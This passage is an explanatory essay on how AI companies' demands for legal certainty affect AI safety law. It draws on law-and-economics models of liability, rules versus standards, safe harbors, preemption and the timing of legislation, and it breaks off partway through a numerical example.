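# How Industry Demand for Legal Certainty Shapes AI Safety Regulation

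## What legal certainty means and how laws provide it

Legal certainty is a firm's ability to know in advance what the law requires of it and what it will owe if harm occurs. Lawyers usually treat it as one part of the rule of law, and it protects everyone, including companies. *The Rule of Law Checklist* (2016), by the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, the Venice Commission, divides legal certainty into eight headings. They include access to legislation and court decisions, foreseeability, stability, respect for legitimate expectations, and a bar on retroactive laws, but none of the eight is a guarantee against lawsuits. The Commission updated the checklist in December 2025 but made only limited changes to its main structure, according to the Council of Europe's *Venice Commission adopts its Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025).

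Companies that build risky technology, such as cars, medical devices and AI systems, often use "certainty" to describe several different requests. They want clear requirements, which help them plan and price their products, but they also want caps on damages, protection for firms that follow a fixed list of rules, and one national law in place of many state laws. These requests have quite different effects on safety because they change different parts of how the law controls risk.

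### Control before harm and liability after it

The state can regulate harm in two ways. It can set requirements before anyone gets hurt, such as a test, a licence, a design feature, or a document that an inspector can read. It can also let an injured person sue afterwards and make the firm pay. The prospect of paying gives the firm a reason to take care, meaning to spend or give up something to make harm less likely or less severe.

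Some activities suit one approach much better than the other. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, give the example of a homeowner felling a tree, where the threat of a lawsuit is cheaper than a permit system. They think regulation is cheaper for air pollution, since everyone who breathes the air would otherwise have to sue the polluters. Many industries face both approaches. A drug company in the United States must run specific tests before the Food and Drug Administration will license its product, and patients can still sue over injuries afterwards.

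Liability has two main forms. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than a court considers due. If a demolition company's blast cracks a neighbour's wall, strict liability makes the company pay even if it took every precaution. Under negligence, the neighbour must show that the company skipped a precaution it should have taken. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains that negligence is the usual rule and that courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives.

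Shavell's basic model shows how either rule can produce the right amount of care. Let x be what the firm spends on care, h the harm from an accident, and p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of spending. The right amount of care for society minimizes the total, x + p(x)h. For example, suppose an accident would do $10 million of harm and has a 2 percent chance of happening if the firm spends nothing on care, so the expected harm is $200,000. Spending $50,000 on testing cuts the chance to 1 percent and the total to $150,000. Spending another $80,000 cuts the chance to half a percent but raises the total to $180,000, so $50,000 of testing is the best choice.

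A firm under strict liability bears all of those costs itself, so it makes the same choice. A firm under negligence also makes it, provided that the court sets due care at $50,000, because spending less exposes the firm to the whole loss and spending more does not benefit it. After the testing, $100,000 of expected harm remains. The firm pays for this harm under strict liability, but the victims bear it under negligence. Shavell shows that a firm under negligence will therefore carry on more of the risky activity than it should. Judges also have a harder task under negligence, because they must decide how much care was right, while under strict liability they only have to measure the harm.

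Neither lawsuits nor advance requirements work perfectly alone. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four things that decide which works better: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk, whether the firm could afford to pay for the harm, how likely the firm is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Harm from AI can be hard to sue over. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, notes that a person whom an AI system has wrongly turned down for a job may struggle to prove it, or may never learn that software played a part in the decision. This supports checking systems beforehand, but regulators know less than developers about what new systems can do, which supports keeping liability as well. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of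 Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that using both is generally better than relying on either.

Kolstad and his co-authors model a firm that does not know where a court will set due care, using genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example. The firm may take too much care or too little, and an advance requirement can correct the error. If courts can still hold the firm liable, the requirement should generally be lower than the level of care that society wants, because the threat of a lawsuit will lead the firm to take more care than the requirement demands. The requirement should rise to the full level only where the firm faces no liability. This result matters for any bargain over certainty because it implies that a legislature cannot safely remove liability while keeping modest requirements that were designed to work alongside it.

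Governments have not settled how to combine rules that apply before AI causes harm with liability afterward. NTIA left open how the two should interact. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to accompany the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) recounts that the EU never adopted the directive but did revise its general law on defective products.

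### Four things that "certainty" can mean

A firm that asks for legal certainty may want any of four things: clear content (it can tell what the law requires), uniformity (the requirement is the same everywhere), finality (the requirement will not change), or immunity (it can no longer be sued). Lobbyists and lawmakers often treat these as the same thing, but a law can easily provide one without the others.

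American vehicle law sets uniform safety standards without giving carmakers general immunity from lawsuits. Under the federal safety statute, reproduced by Duke University (2021), a state may enforce its own vehicle safety standard only if it is identical to the federal one, though the state may require more of vehicles it buys for its own use. A carmaker can therefore design to one standard for the whole country. But the statute also provides, in the U.S. Code, that compliance with a federal standard "does not exempt a person from liability at common law" (law made by judges through decided cases), so a jury may still find that meeting the standard was not enough. Both provisions date from the original Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Geier v American Honda Amicus Merits* brief. The Supreme Court made an exception in that case in 2000, when it held that federal law blocked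 a suit over a missing airbag because the suit conflicted with a federal standard that deliberately gave manufacturers a choice of restraints.

The EU AI Act also applies uniformly across all member states, but parts of it are unclear. Articles 9 and 15 require documents showing that a high-risk system manages its risks and performs accurately and securely. Neither article specifies what form this evidence must take. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using measured failure rates.

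Colorado shows that written rules give firms little certainty unless they are final. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The first law never took effect (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026), so any firm that had prepared for it had prepared for requirements that never applied. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027, and in October 2026 the state was still consulting on the detailed rules. The attorney general's office offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjusted. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, replied in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a statement does not bind future enforcement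 and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan against. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, or failing that a grace period or staged dates. The state could meet this complaint about finality and timing without weakening any requirement.

A law can also grant immunity without setting a safety standard. A cap on damages, for example, limits what a firm can owe but doesn't specify what it should test. Suppose the law in the earlier example capped damages at $2 million. With no precautions, the firm's expected damages would fall to $40,000. Testing costs $50,000, so the firm would save money by skipping it, though an accident would do as much harm as before. Shavell describes the same effect in firms whose assets are too small to cover the harm they might cause.

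Firms in the same industry do not all rank the four in the same way. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on AI auditing, one on who may verify AI systems and one setting up a register of auditors. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because a California-specific regime could add to regulatory fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. Both organisations favoured uniform rules, but only the trade association opposed the state's laws for lack of uniformity.

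### Precise rules and open standards

Clear content is the kind of certainty that legal theorists have studied most closely, usually as a choice between two ways of writing a requirement. A precise rule has its content fixed before anyone acts: a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, or a list of documents to file. An open standard leaves a court or regulator to fill in the content afterwards, as with "drive at a reasonable speed" or "take reasonable care". (A technical standard is something else again, a specification from a standards body, and it is often very precise.)

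Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, analyzes the choice between precise rules and open standards by comparing their costs. A rule usually costs more to create, because the lawmaker has to study the problem and settle the answer in advance. A standard costs less to enact but more to use, because each person who wants to obey it must work out what it means, and each court must do so again when a dispute arises. If a rule costs F more to write and saves s each time someone applies it, its total cost is lower when n × s exceeds F, where n is the number of uses. This is why traffic law contains so many numerical limits. When a situation comes up rarely, or never twice in the same form, it makes more sense to wait for the case and decide it then.

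Firms are also more likely to follow a precise rule because they can look it up cheaply, whereas a firm that would have to pay lawyers and engineers to interpret an open standard may guess instead. This is a safety argument for precision, separate from sparing firms liability. However, precise rules tend to catch some harmless conduct and miss some that is dangerous. Kaplow warns against blaming all of this on precision, since how detailed a law is and when its content is decided are separate matters. A rule fixed in advance can be intricate, and a court applying an open standard can use a crude test.

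AI law contains both types, sometimes in the same statute. The EU AI Act's risk management requirement is fairly open-ended, while its threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk is a specific number, 10^25 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a computer performs in training the model). Others can easily reuse such a number, though it is harder to say whether this one reflects how dangerous a model is. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal about scientific publishing, uses the same threshold as one of two tests of which models count as "frontier".

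Kaplow's calculation gives different results for different parts of the industry. Thousands of employers may use similar hiring software, so there is a good case for settling the requirements once. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, are few, and each new model may raise problems that the last one did not. A precise rule for them applies fewer times before it needs rewriting, and if nobody rewrites it, it can stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date.

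### The legal devices

Lawmakers supply the different kinds of certainty through a small set of devices. The table gives their usual form; actual statutes vary.

| Device | What the firm must do | What it is protected from | Who can change the terms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | Meet the conditions that the law states | Liability or penalties, in whole or in part | The legislature, or an agency if the law lets it set the conditions |
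| Rebuttable presumption | Meet the stated conditions | Having to prove its compliance, unless the other side produces evidence against it | The legislature; a court can also set the presumption aside in a particular case |
| Affirmative defence | Plead and prove, once accused, that it met the conditions | Liability for that claim, if the proof succeeds | The legislature, or the certifying body if the law relies on its certificate |
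| Technical standard | Build, test or document the product as the specification requires | Nothing by itself; a law or court must give it effect | The standards body; lawmakers or regulators decide whether to recognise a new version |
| Liability shield | Often nothing beyond belonging to the protected class | Damages for a class of harms, entirely or above a cap | The legislature |
| Preemption | Obey the higher-level law, if it imposes any duty | State or local requirements, and sometimes lawsuits under state law | The higher-level legislature, or an agency acting within powers it has granted |

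The first three devices differ mainly in who has to prove what. Suppose a law protects firms whose AI systems hold a safety certificate, and a certified system injures someone. Under a full safe harbor, a firm that meets the conditions wins even if the injured person shows that a sensible developer would have done more. Under a rebuttable presumption, the injured person can win by showing this. An affirmative defence can protect as completely as a safe harbor, but the firm must prove that it qualifies. The labels overlap in practice, and a legislature can write a safe harbor as an affirmative defence.

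The conditions attached to a safe harbor matter at least as much as the label. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes safe harbors for firms that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. This arrangement gives the public information it would otherwise lack and a repaired system. A safe harbor granted for filing a form would give the public much less. Some commenters to NTIA doubted that AI companies should have safe harbors at all for harm from their systems, while a number favored protecting researchers who test those systems in good faith.

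Technical standards can shape liability even when no statute mentions them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, points out that they steer judges and juries towards the precautions a reasonable firm would have considered. A legislature can go further and give certified firms an affirmative defence, but the same study warns that this may lock a premature or slow-to-update standard into law.

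The sharpest dispute over who may set the terms is about preemption. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress can displace state law within its constitutional powers, and it can do so for a limited time. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from members of both parties that would preempt state AI laws for three years. Firms would get uniform rules for a known period, and Congress would have to act again to extend it.

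An end date like this is one way to address a problem that all six devices share. Firms value certainty because they can rely on it, but the more they can rely on a promise, the harder it becomes for the public to ask for better terms. This raises the questions of what the public gets in return for the certainty it grants and whether it can change the terms once it learns more.

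## Why firms want clear rules and what they ask for

When a firm asks lawmakers for clear rules, the public may want them too. Nobody gains if the firm misreads the law and spends money on useless precautions or skips useful ones. But economists studying how firms respond to unpredictable law have found that clearer law does not always make people safer.

### How a vague law changes care

Calfee and Craswell (1985) wrote *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition and consumer protection agency. The paper models a firm that must choose its level of care before it knows how much a court will require. In one example, a railway's engines throw sparks into neighbouring fields. The railway can fit better spark arresters or run fewer trains, but it knows only that it must take "reasonable" care.

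In Shavell's basic model, a firm that pays for all the harm it causes minimizes x + p(x)h, its spending on care plus the expected harm. Under a vague negligence standard it pays only if a court finds it liable. Call the chance of this q(x), which falls as care rises. The firm now minimizes x + q(x)p(x)h. (Calfee and Craswell let x stand for carelessness, so their signs run the other way.)

At the level of care that is best for society, one more dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. The firm expects to save only q(x) of that dollar, because it might not have been held liable for that harm, so it loses 1 − q(x). But the extra dollar also lowers the firm's chance of being held liable for the remaining harm. If it lowers q by r, the firm saves another r × p(x)h. The firm will want to take too much care if this second saving is larger than 1 − q(x), and too little if it is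 smaller.

An example with three levels of care shows both results. The figures are in millions of dollars, and the last three columns give the firm's own expected cost, which is its spending on care plus its expected damages.

| Care level | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost if the court reliably requires level 1 | Firm's cost if the chances of liability are 1, 0.5 and 0 | Firm's cost if the chances are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30 |
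|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 7 |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 9 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 10.4 |

Level 1 care is best for society, and a firm that knows the court requires it will choose it. If the chances of being held liable at levels 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.5 and 0, moving from level 1 to level 2 costs the firm another 4 but cuts expected damages by 5, so it takes too much care. If the chances are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.30, care barely affects whether the firm is held liable. Moving from level 0 to level 1 then costs 4 but cuts expected damages by only 3.7, so the firm takes no care.

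A vague law can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on how much taking care reduces a firm's chance of being held liable. The reduction should be large where courts can see which precautions a firm took and disagree only about how many were enough. It will be small where liability depends mostly on whether victims find out what happened, as it may for job applicants rejected by software. Some harm from AI is probably of this second kind, and a vague law is likely to make firms less careful about it.

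Clear content would help in such cases. Suppose that only 35 percent of victims ever sue, but the firm knows that level 1 will satisfy the court. Level 0 costs it 7 in expected damages, while level 1 costs it 4 with no damages, so it moves up to level 1. (If fewer than 20 percent sued, it would stay at level 0.) Immunity would have the opposite effect. If no court could hold the firm liable at any level of care, level 0 would cost it nothing and it would have no financial reason to take more care.

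Lawmakers could also leave the standard vague and change the damages. Doubling them in the last column of the table makes the firm's costs 14, 10.6 and 12.8. Halving them where the chances are 1, 0.5 and 0 makes its costs 10, 6.5 and 8. In both cases the firm chooses level 1. Economists have traditionally recommended dividing the penalty by the chance of punishment. Calfee and Craswell show that this makes the penalty too high when a negligent firm must pay for all the harm from its accidents, because the fear of falling below the standard already pushes the firm towards more care. Firms therefore have a reasonable argument for lower damages, but only where vague law is already making them too careful.

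### When uncertainty hurts the firm

Whether vague law makes a firm better or worse off is a separate question from how it affects the firm's level of care. Baker and Raskolnikov model the firm's payoff in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* and find that vague law hurts firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that regulators or plaintiffs mostly pursue the worst offenders.

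Their example is a livestock business that must avoid being a "significant" polluter without knowing how a regulator will interpret the word. Suppose the business captures 50 percent of its waste, and the regulator is equally likely to require 40 or 60 percent. Half the time, the business falls 10 points short. If the law were vaguer, so that the requirement was equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, the business would still fall short half the time, but by 30 points. If regulators pursue one in ten of the small shortfalls and half of the large ones, the vaguer law raises the chance of a penalty from 5 to 25 percent. The business gains nothing when the requirement turns out to be low, because beating a standard by 30 points earns no more than beating it by 10. Penalties that grow with the size of the violation also make vagueness worse for the business.

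Large companies sometimes accept a stricter rule in exchange for a clearer one. In an accounting firm's survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, three quarters said they would pay higher taxes for more clarity about acceptable tax planning, according to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, a research summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. However, respondents didn't have to act on their answers, and their views on tax may not carry over to safety regulation.

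Other kinds of uncertainty do no harm in the model. A firm that cares only about its average costs is indifferent between a certain fine of $2 million and an even chance of $1 million or $3 million. A cap on damages makes liability more predictable, but on this analysis most of its value to a large firm comes from lowering average liability. A company that a single judgment could bankrupt may value the predictability more.

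Vagueness can even benefit a firm that needs permission before it acts. Baker and Raskolnikov assume a cautious regulator who approves only proposals that clearly exceed the standard. The livestock business would then prefer the vaguer law, because it would comfortably exceed a requirement of 20 percent, and if the requirement were 80, the size of its shortfall would not matter. The model covers the chance of approval but not what a firm loses while it waits for an answer.

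### When uncertainty helps the public

*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) argues that an uncertain threshold can sort firms better than a certain one. Its example is EU competition law, which exempts certain agreements between suppliers and retailers if the firms' market shares are below 30 percent. Firms know roughly how large they are but cannot predict exactly how the European Commission will measure their share.

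Suppose the fine is 100. A firm with a 25 percent share thinks there is a one in five chance that the Commission will measure its share at more than 30 percent and fine it, so it goes ahead only if the agreement is worth more than 20 to it. A firm with a 35 percent share thinks the chance of a fine is four in five, so it goes ahead only if the agreement is worth more than 80. If the measurement were exact, every firm below the 30 percent threshold would go ahead, however little it gained, and a firm above it would go ahead only if it gained more than 100. Uncertainty discourages low-value conduct just inside the law and permits some high-value conduct just outside it. Lang proves that this raises total welfare if the authority has set the threshold well.

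Lang's argument assumes that private gain and harm to others are unrelated among firms in the same observable circumstances, which may not be true for AI. If the most profitable AI releases are also the most dangerous, an uncertain threshold will let through the releases that a regulator most wants to stop.

Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024) argue in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty* that a single known negligence standard leads firms with quite different costs to take the same care, since they gain nothing by doing more. If firms are unsure what the standard requires, those that can take care at lower cost will take more of it. Firms may also judge what is "reasonable" by their own situation. A developer with a large testing team may assume that courts expect a lot of testing, while a start-up may assume that they expect less. Both assumptions would push care in a sensible direction,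 because society benefits when firms that can take care at lower cost take more of it.

These models narrow the case for clarity. Precise rules do the most good where firms are alike and the regulator knows roughly what they should do, but open standards have more to offer where firms differ in ways the regulator cannot see.

### What delay and doubt cost

Medical devices provide some of the best measurements of how much regulatory uncertainty harms firms. *Innovation Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2014) used US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approvals between 1977 and 2007 to compare the first device in each new product category with the second. The first devices spent 34 percent longer in the approval process, a difference of 7.2 months. For drugs, the first entrants were approved slightly faster than later ones.

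The published version, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), estimates that a delay of this length adds at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. *Study* (Densford, 2015), a trade press report on the research, gives a conservative figure of $6.7 million on top of the average cost of about $94 million.

Stern found that the novelty of pioneers' technology, which could make it harder to assess, explained little of the delay. For example, the FDA first approved an implantable defibrillator in 1983, and from 1998 it put some modified versions in a new product category. Those versions faced a delay, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, although the agency had been reviewing defibrillators for years.

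Written guidance made a much bigger difference. Stern looked at nine devices for which the FDA had published what an application should contain and how the agency would evaluate the evidence. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation* reports that approval times for later entrants fell by about 40 percent, or 6.1 months. The drop was about 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents and 2.8 months for heart valves.

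The result supports clear content, and it qualifies the idea that firms benefit from vagueness when they need prior approval. A vague standard may improve a firm's chance of approval, but the firm still has to spend time finding out what evidence to collect. The result does not show that guidance makes devices safer, because Stern measured approval times, not injuries. Some of the improvement may also come from what reviewers learned from the early applications. The FDA cannot easily write good guidance for a type of device it has never assessed, so the first applicant usually has to apply without it.

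The evidence on AI companies is weaker but more directly relevant. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI systems or oversee their use in companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work, on matters such as fairness, privacy and safety, a lower priority than developing products. Staff who wanted money for this work often cited laws already in force, such as the EU's data protection regulation, and upcoming ones, such as the AI Act.

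So regulation can make firms more careful before it takes effect. Firms set up internal policies, budgets and specialist jobs because they expected scrutiny, even where they did not yet know the details. This counts against the argument that companies need a complete rulebook before they can begin. It suggests that they need to believe a law is coming, and a legislature that keeps postponing its law may weaken that belief.

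The finding about regulation is based on a handful of the 161 studies, and mostly on what staff said about their own employers. Most of the studies relied on interviews, and only two used controlled experiments. Most of the research also concerns older kinds of AI rather than generative models. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft. The review provides fairly good evidence of how employees argue for a budget, but little evidence of how much harm the spending prevents.

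Deng and colleagues also warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company creates committees and documents that satisfy a regulator but do not change its products. They draw on legal research into how American employers responded to anti-discrimination laws. Those laws were vague, so employers created procedures, and courts began to treat the procedures as evidence of good faith. In the model above, this means that more paperwork, rather than more care, reduced the chance of liability, which gave firms a reason to produce more paperwork.

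### What AI companies and trade groups asked for

The industry's requests in 2025 and 2026 covered all four meanings of certainty: clear content, uniformity, finality and immunity.

OpenAI's request to Congress in September 2026 was mainly about what AI rules should require and making them uniform nationwide. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted binding requirements based on what a model can do, including testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also the company most supportive of cross-party talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. OpenAI's proposals would add to firms' duties as well as clarify them.

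The US Chamber of Commerce also wanted uniformity, but was much less keen on new rules for AI. Its technology lead, Jordan Crenshaw, told a conference in July 2025 that differing state laws put a heavy burden on small businesses. He proposed a national privacy standard or exemptions for small firms from state rules, according to the Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation* (2025). He also wanted governments to rely on existing law against fraud and discrimination, and to pass new laws only for gaps such as deepfakes. Much of that existing law consists of open standards, so the Chamber was asking for one set of rules across the country without asking for especially precise ones.

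When firms asked for finality, they mostly asked for time. The Chamber asked for twelve months between Colorado's final rules and the first obligations, and companies called for delays to parts of the EU AI Act. A fixed delay gives firms time to prepare for a known rule, but an open-ended one leaves them less certain than before because they no longer know when or whether the rule will apply.

Proposals for immunity took several forms, including Illinois SB 3444, a bill to limit frontier developers' liability, and requests for federal preemption, which can also block lawsuits under state law. Most recently, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption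 to defense bill*, reports that senators tried to attach an exemption to the annual defence bill.

The legal risk behind the request is real. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could hurt their paying subscribers.

Unlike a shield against injury claims, an antitrust exemption could in principle lead developers to take more care. A developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. If all the developers agree to delay, each loses fewer customers. However, competitors allowed to agree on the pace of development may also find it easier to raise prices or keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The exemption's effect would depend largely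 on whether it covered only named safety measures, whether a public body had to approve each agreement, and when the exemption expired.

### Who gains

Large companies and start-ups both have reasons to want clear rules, but the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a start-up's revenue. If it costs $2 million a year to work out what the law requires and document the answer, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.02 percent of it, while a start-up with $10 million spends 20 percent. A short, clear rule that replaces months of legal advice would therefore help the start-up more, though a clear rule that is long and requires many filings could cost it more than a vague one.

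Stern's work points to the same problem. Firms short of money made up a 25 to 52 percent smaller share of pioneers than of follow-on entrants. This fits the idea that uncertainty keeps smaller companies out of new markets, though they may have other reasons to avoid going first. Guidance would lower that barrier. But Stern also suggests that firms should help the FDA develop its evaluation standards early on, and firms already dealing with the agency are best placed to do so. They can supply knowledge it lacks, but they can also steer it towards tests that suit their own products.

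Start-ups might spend some of the savings on safety, but there is no guarantee. Deng and colleagues report that staff in start-ups find it even harder than those in large technology companies to get support for responsible AI work, because survival comes first. Exempting small firms altogether, as the Chamber suggested for state rules, would relieve the pressure on them but leave their customers with less protection, even though a small company's hiring software can treat an applicant as unfairly as a large company's.

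Incumbents gain most clearly when the law protects a class of firm instead of a kind of conduct. Michigan, for example, reserved part of its autonomous vehicle law for carmakers. An antitrust exemption for a few frontier developers could have a similar effect, which is presumably why the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging".

### Teachout's charge and the industry's answer

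In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), Fordham law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that AI companies are using the danger of their own products as a reason to escape ordinary law. She thinks their requests for a special AI regulator, preemption of state law and immunity from laws against collusion all serve that purpose.

Teachout offers three explanations. Many AI companies share investors and staff with the internet companies that grew up under Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. They came to expect that a new technology would get its own rules. She also thinks people trained in forecasting and threat modelling often know little about how law already deals with danger. Finally, she thinks escaping existing law could be worth trillions to the companies, and that they would find a new system of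 regulation much easier to control than an established one.

She would instead strengthen existing law and add safety laws. She argues that the threat of liability affects investors as well as engineers, since investors avoid products that could lead to ruinous claims. In her account, lawsuits made cars safer and forced drugmakers to disclose risks that regulators had missed. She also wants many enforcers, including state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, so that a company cannot escape the law by capturing one federal agency.

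The industry says publicly that it wants more regulation and that the government is not providing it. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes company leaders warning urgently about the dangers of AI while Congress and President Trump showed no hurry to act. The duties that OpenAI proposed would be mandatory, which suggests that it does not simply want to be free of law. The companies also argue that they cannot agree to slow down without legal protection from antitrust law. Teachout replies that they can share safety information without permission to collude. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

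Teachout is more persuasive about immunity than about rules with clear content. A firm that asks which tests it must run is not necessarily avoiding responsibility, and a clear answer may lead it to run more of them. She probably also expects too much of lawsuits after a catastrophe, when the damages would exceed what the company could pay. But she does not propose to rely on lawsuits alone, so much of her dispute with the industry is about what happens to existing law when Congress adds new rules. A federal testing requirement could operate alongside state lawsuits, as vehicle safety standards generally do. An antitrust exemption or a broad preemption clause would remove existing law even if Congress put nothing in its place.

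## What happens when a rule is written before the risk is understood

A company that asks for clear rules early is asking lawmakers to decide what it must do while they still know little about the risk. If they guess wrong, they can change the law later, but that takes time and money, and sometimes it never happens. Economists have borrowed a method from finance to work out when lawmakers should act on what they know and when they should wait.

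### The value of waiting

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) compares passing a law to investing in a productive asset. The legislature spends resources now for later benefits of uncertain size, and it cannot recover those resources if the law turns out badly. It can usually postpone the decision. A law can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, meaning it would do more good than harm if passed today, and still be worth delaying because the legislature may soon know enough to write a better one.

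Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, list the conditions that favour delay in this model: lawmakers cannot recover what they put into the law, the situation is becoming clearer, the law will be worth more later, and it would do little good in the short run. Delaying means losing whatever good the law would have done in the meantime. Parisi and colleagues also consider a case where lawmakers learn by passing the law and watching the results, which is a reason to act sooner. A duty to report AI incidents is an example, since regulators who wait for better information before imposing it may never get that information.

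Pindyck (2001) gives a numerical example of a similar choice in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. A government can spend $2 billion to stop emissions of a pollutant. Each ton in the environment does $20 of harm a year, and in ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal chance. Acting now has a net benefit of $500 million, so it passes a standard cost-benefit test. But waiting ten years and acting only if the figure is $30 is worth $87 million more, because there is a 50% chance that the government never has to spend the $2 billion.

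Small changes to the example reverse the answer. If 1 percent of the pollutant disappears each year instead of 2 percent, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the government can recover 90 percent of the cost by reversing the policy. The case for waiting is therefore stronger when spending can't be recovered and weaker when harm can't be undone. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often have the larger effect. That supports caution about early AI laws, though Pindyck's result on recoverable costs suggests that lawmakers can reduce the problem by making a law easy to reverse.

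*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, applies the argument to AI bills. Rinehart argues that regulators can wait to use their authority until they see where the problems are. He accepts that companies want clear rules to reduce their legal exposure, but warns that badly drafted state laws passed in a hurry to provide them could leave everyone worse off. The argument for waiting is awkward for a firm that opposes early safety rules but wants early certainty, because a liability shield passed before anyone understands the risk is also an investment under uncertainty.

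### Precision and starting dates

*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) shows that the more precise a rule is, the more lawmakers gain by waiting to write it. A court can read "reasonable testing" to include a test that nobody had invented when the law passed, but it cannot easily do this with a list of five named tests. Lawmakers who need to act early can make up for some of their ignorance by writing a less precise rule. Firms that ask for detailed rules early are asking for the kind most likely to go wrong.

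Fon and Parisi (2004), in *Codifications and the Optimal Specificity of Legal Rules*, build obsolescence into the comparison of costs that Kaplow made. In a simplified form of their model, the lawmaker chooses how specific to be, s, to maximize

N × V(s, ω) − F(s) − N × C(s)

where N is how often the law applies, V is its value each time, ω is how fast it goes out of date, F is the cost of writing it and C is the cost of applying it in court. Extra detail adds less value when ω is high, so fast change calls for a less specific law. A high N pulls the other way, as in Kaplow's analysis. For hiring software the model does not settle which matters more, but for frontier models, with few uses and very fast change, both considerations favour open standards.

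Lawmakers can also pass a law now and have it take effect later. In Fagan and Khan's model, a crisis may arrive at any time, and lawmakers announce when a preventive law will start. Citizens then decide how much to prepare, and they prepare less for a distant date because the crisis may come first. But if the law starts too early, the government may, for example, build a sea wall in the wrong place or build one that nobody needed. An earlier date is better when private preparation matters more.

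Preparation matters a great deal in AI because a testing requirement achieves little until developers have the people and methods to do the testing. Deng and colleagues report that staff cited the coming AI Act when asking for money, which fits this model, though the EU has since postponed some of the Act's deadlines. However, the model assumes that citizens and lawmakers want the same outcome. A developer that profits from a risky product may sell as much of it as possible before the law takes effect.

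A later start can also help a law pass. Fagan's *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* discusses a proposal based on the idea that lawmakers who cannot agree to a difficult reform that starts now may agree to one that starts later.

### A two-period example

Suppose the risk from a new AI product is equally likely to be mild or severe, and everyone learns which after the first period. The table gives the costs for one period, in units that could be millions of dollars.

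| Care level | Cost of care | Harm if mild | Harm if severe | Total if mild | Total if severe | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 30 | 4 | 30 | 17 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 20 | 3 | 21 | 12 |
| High | 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

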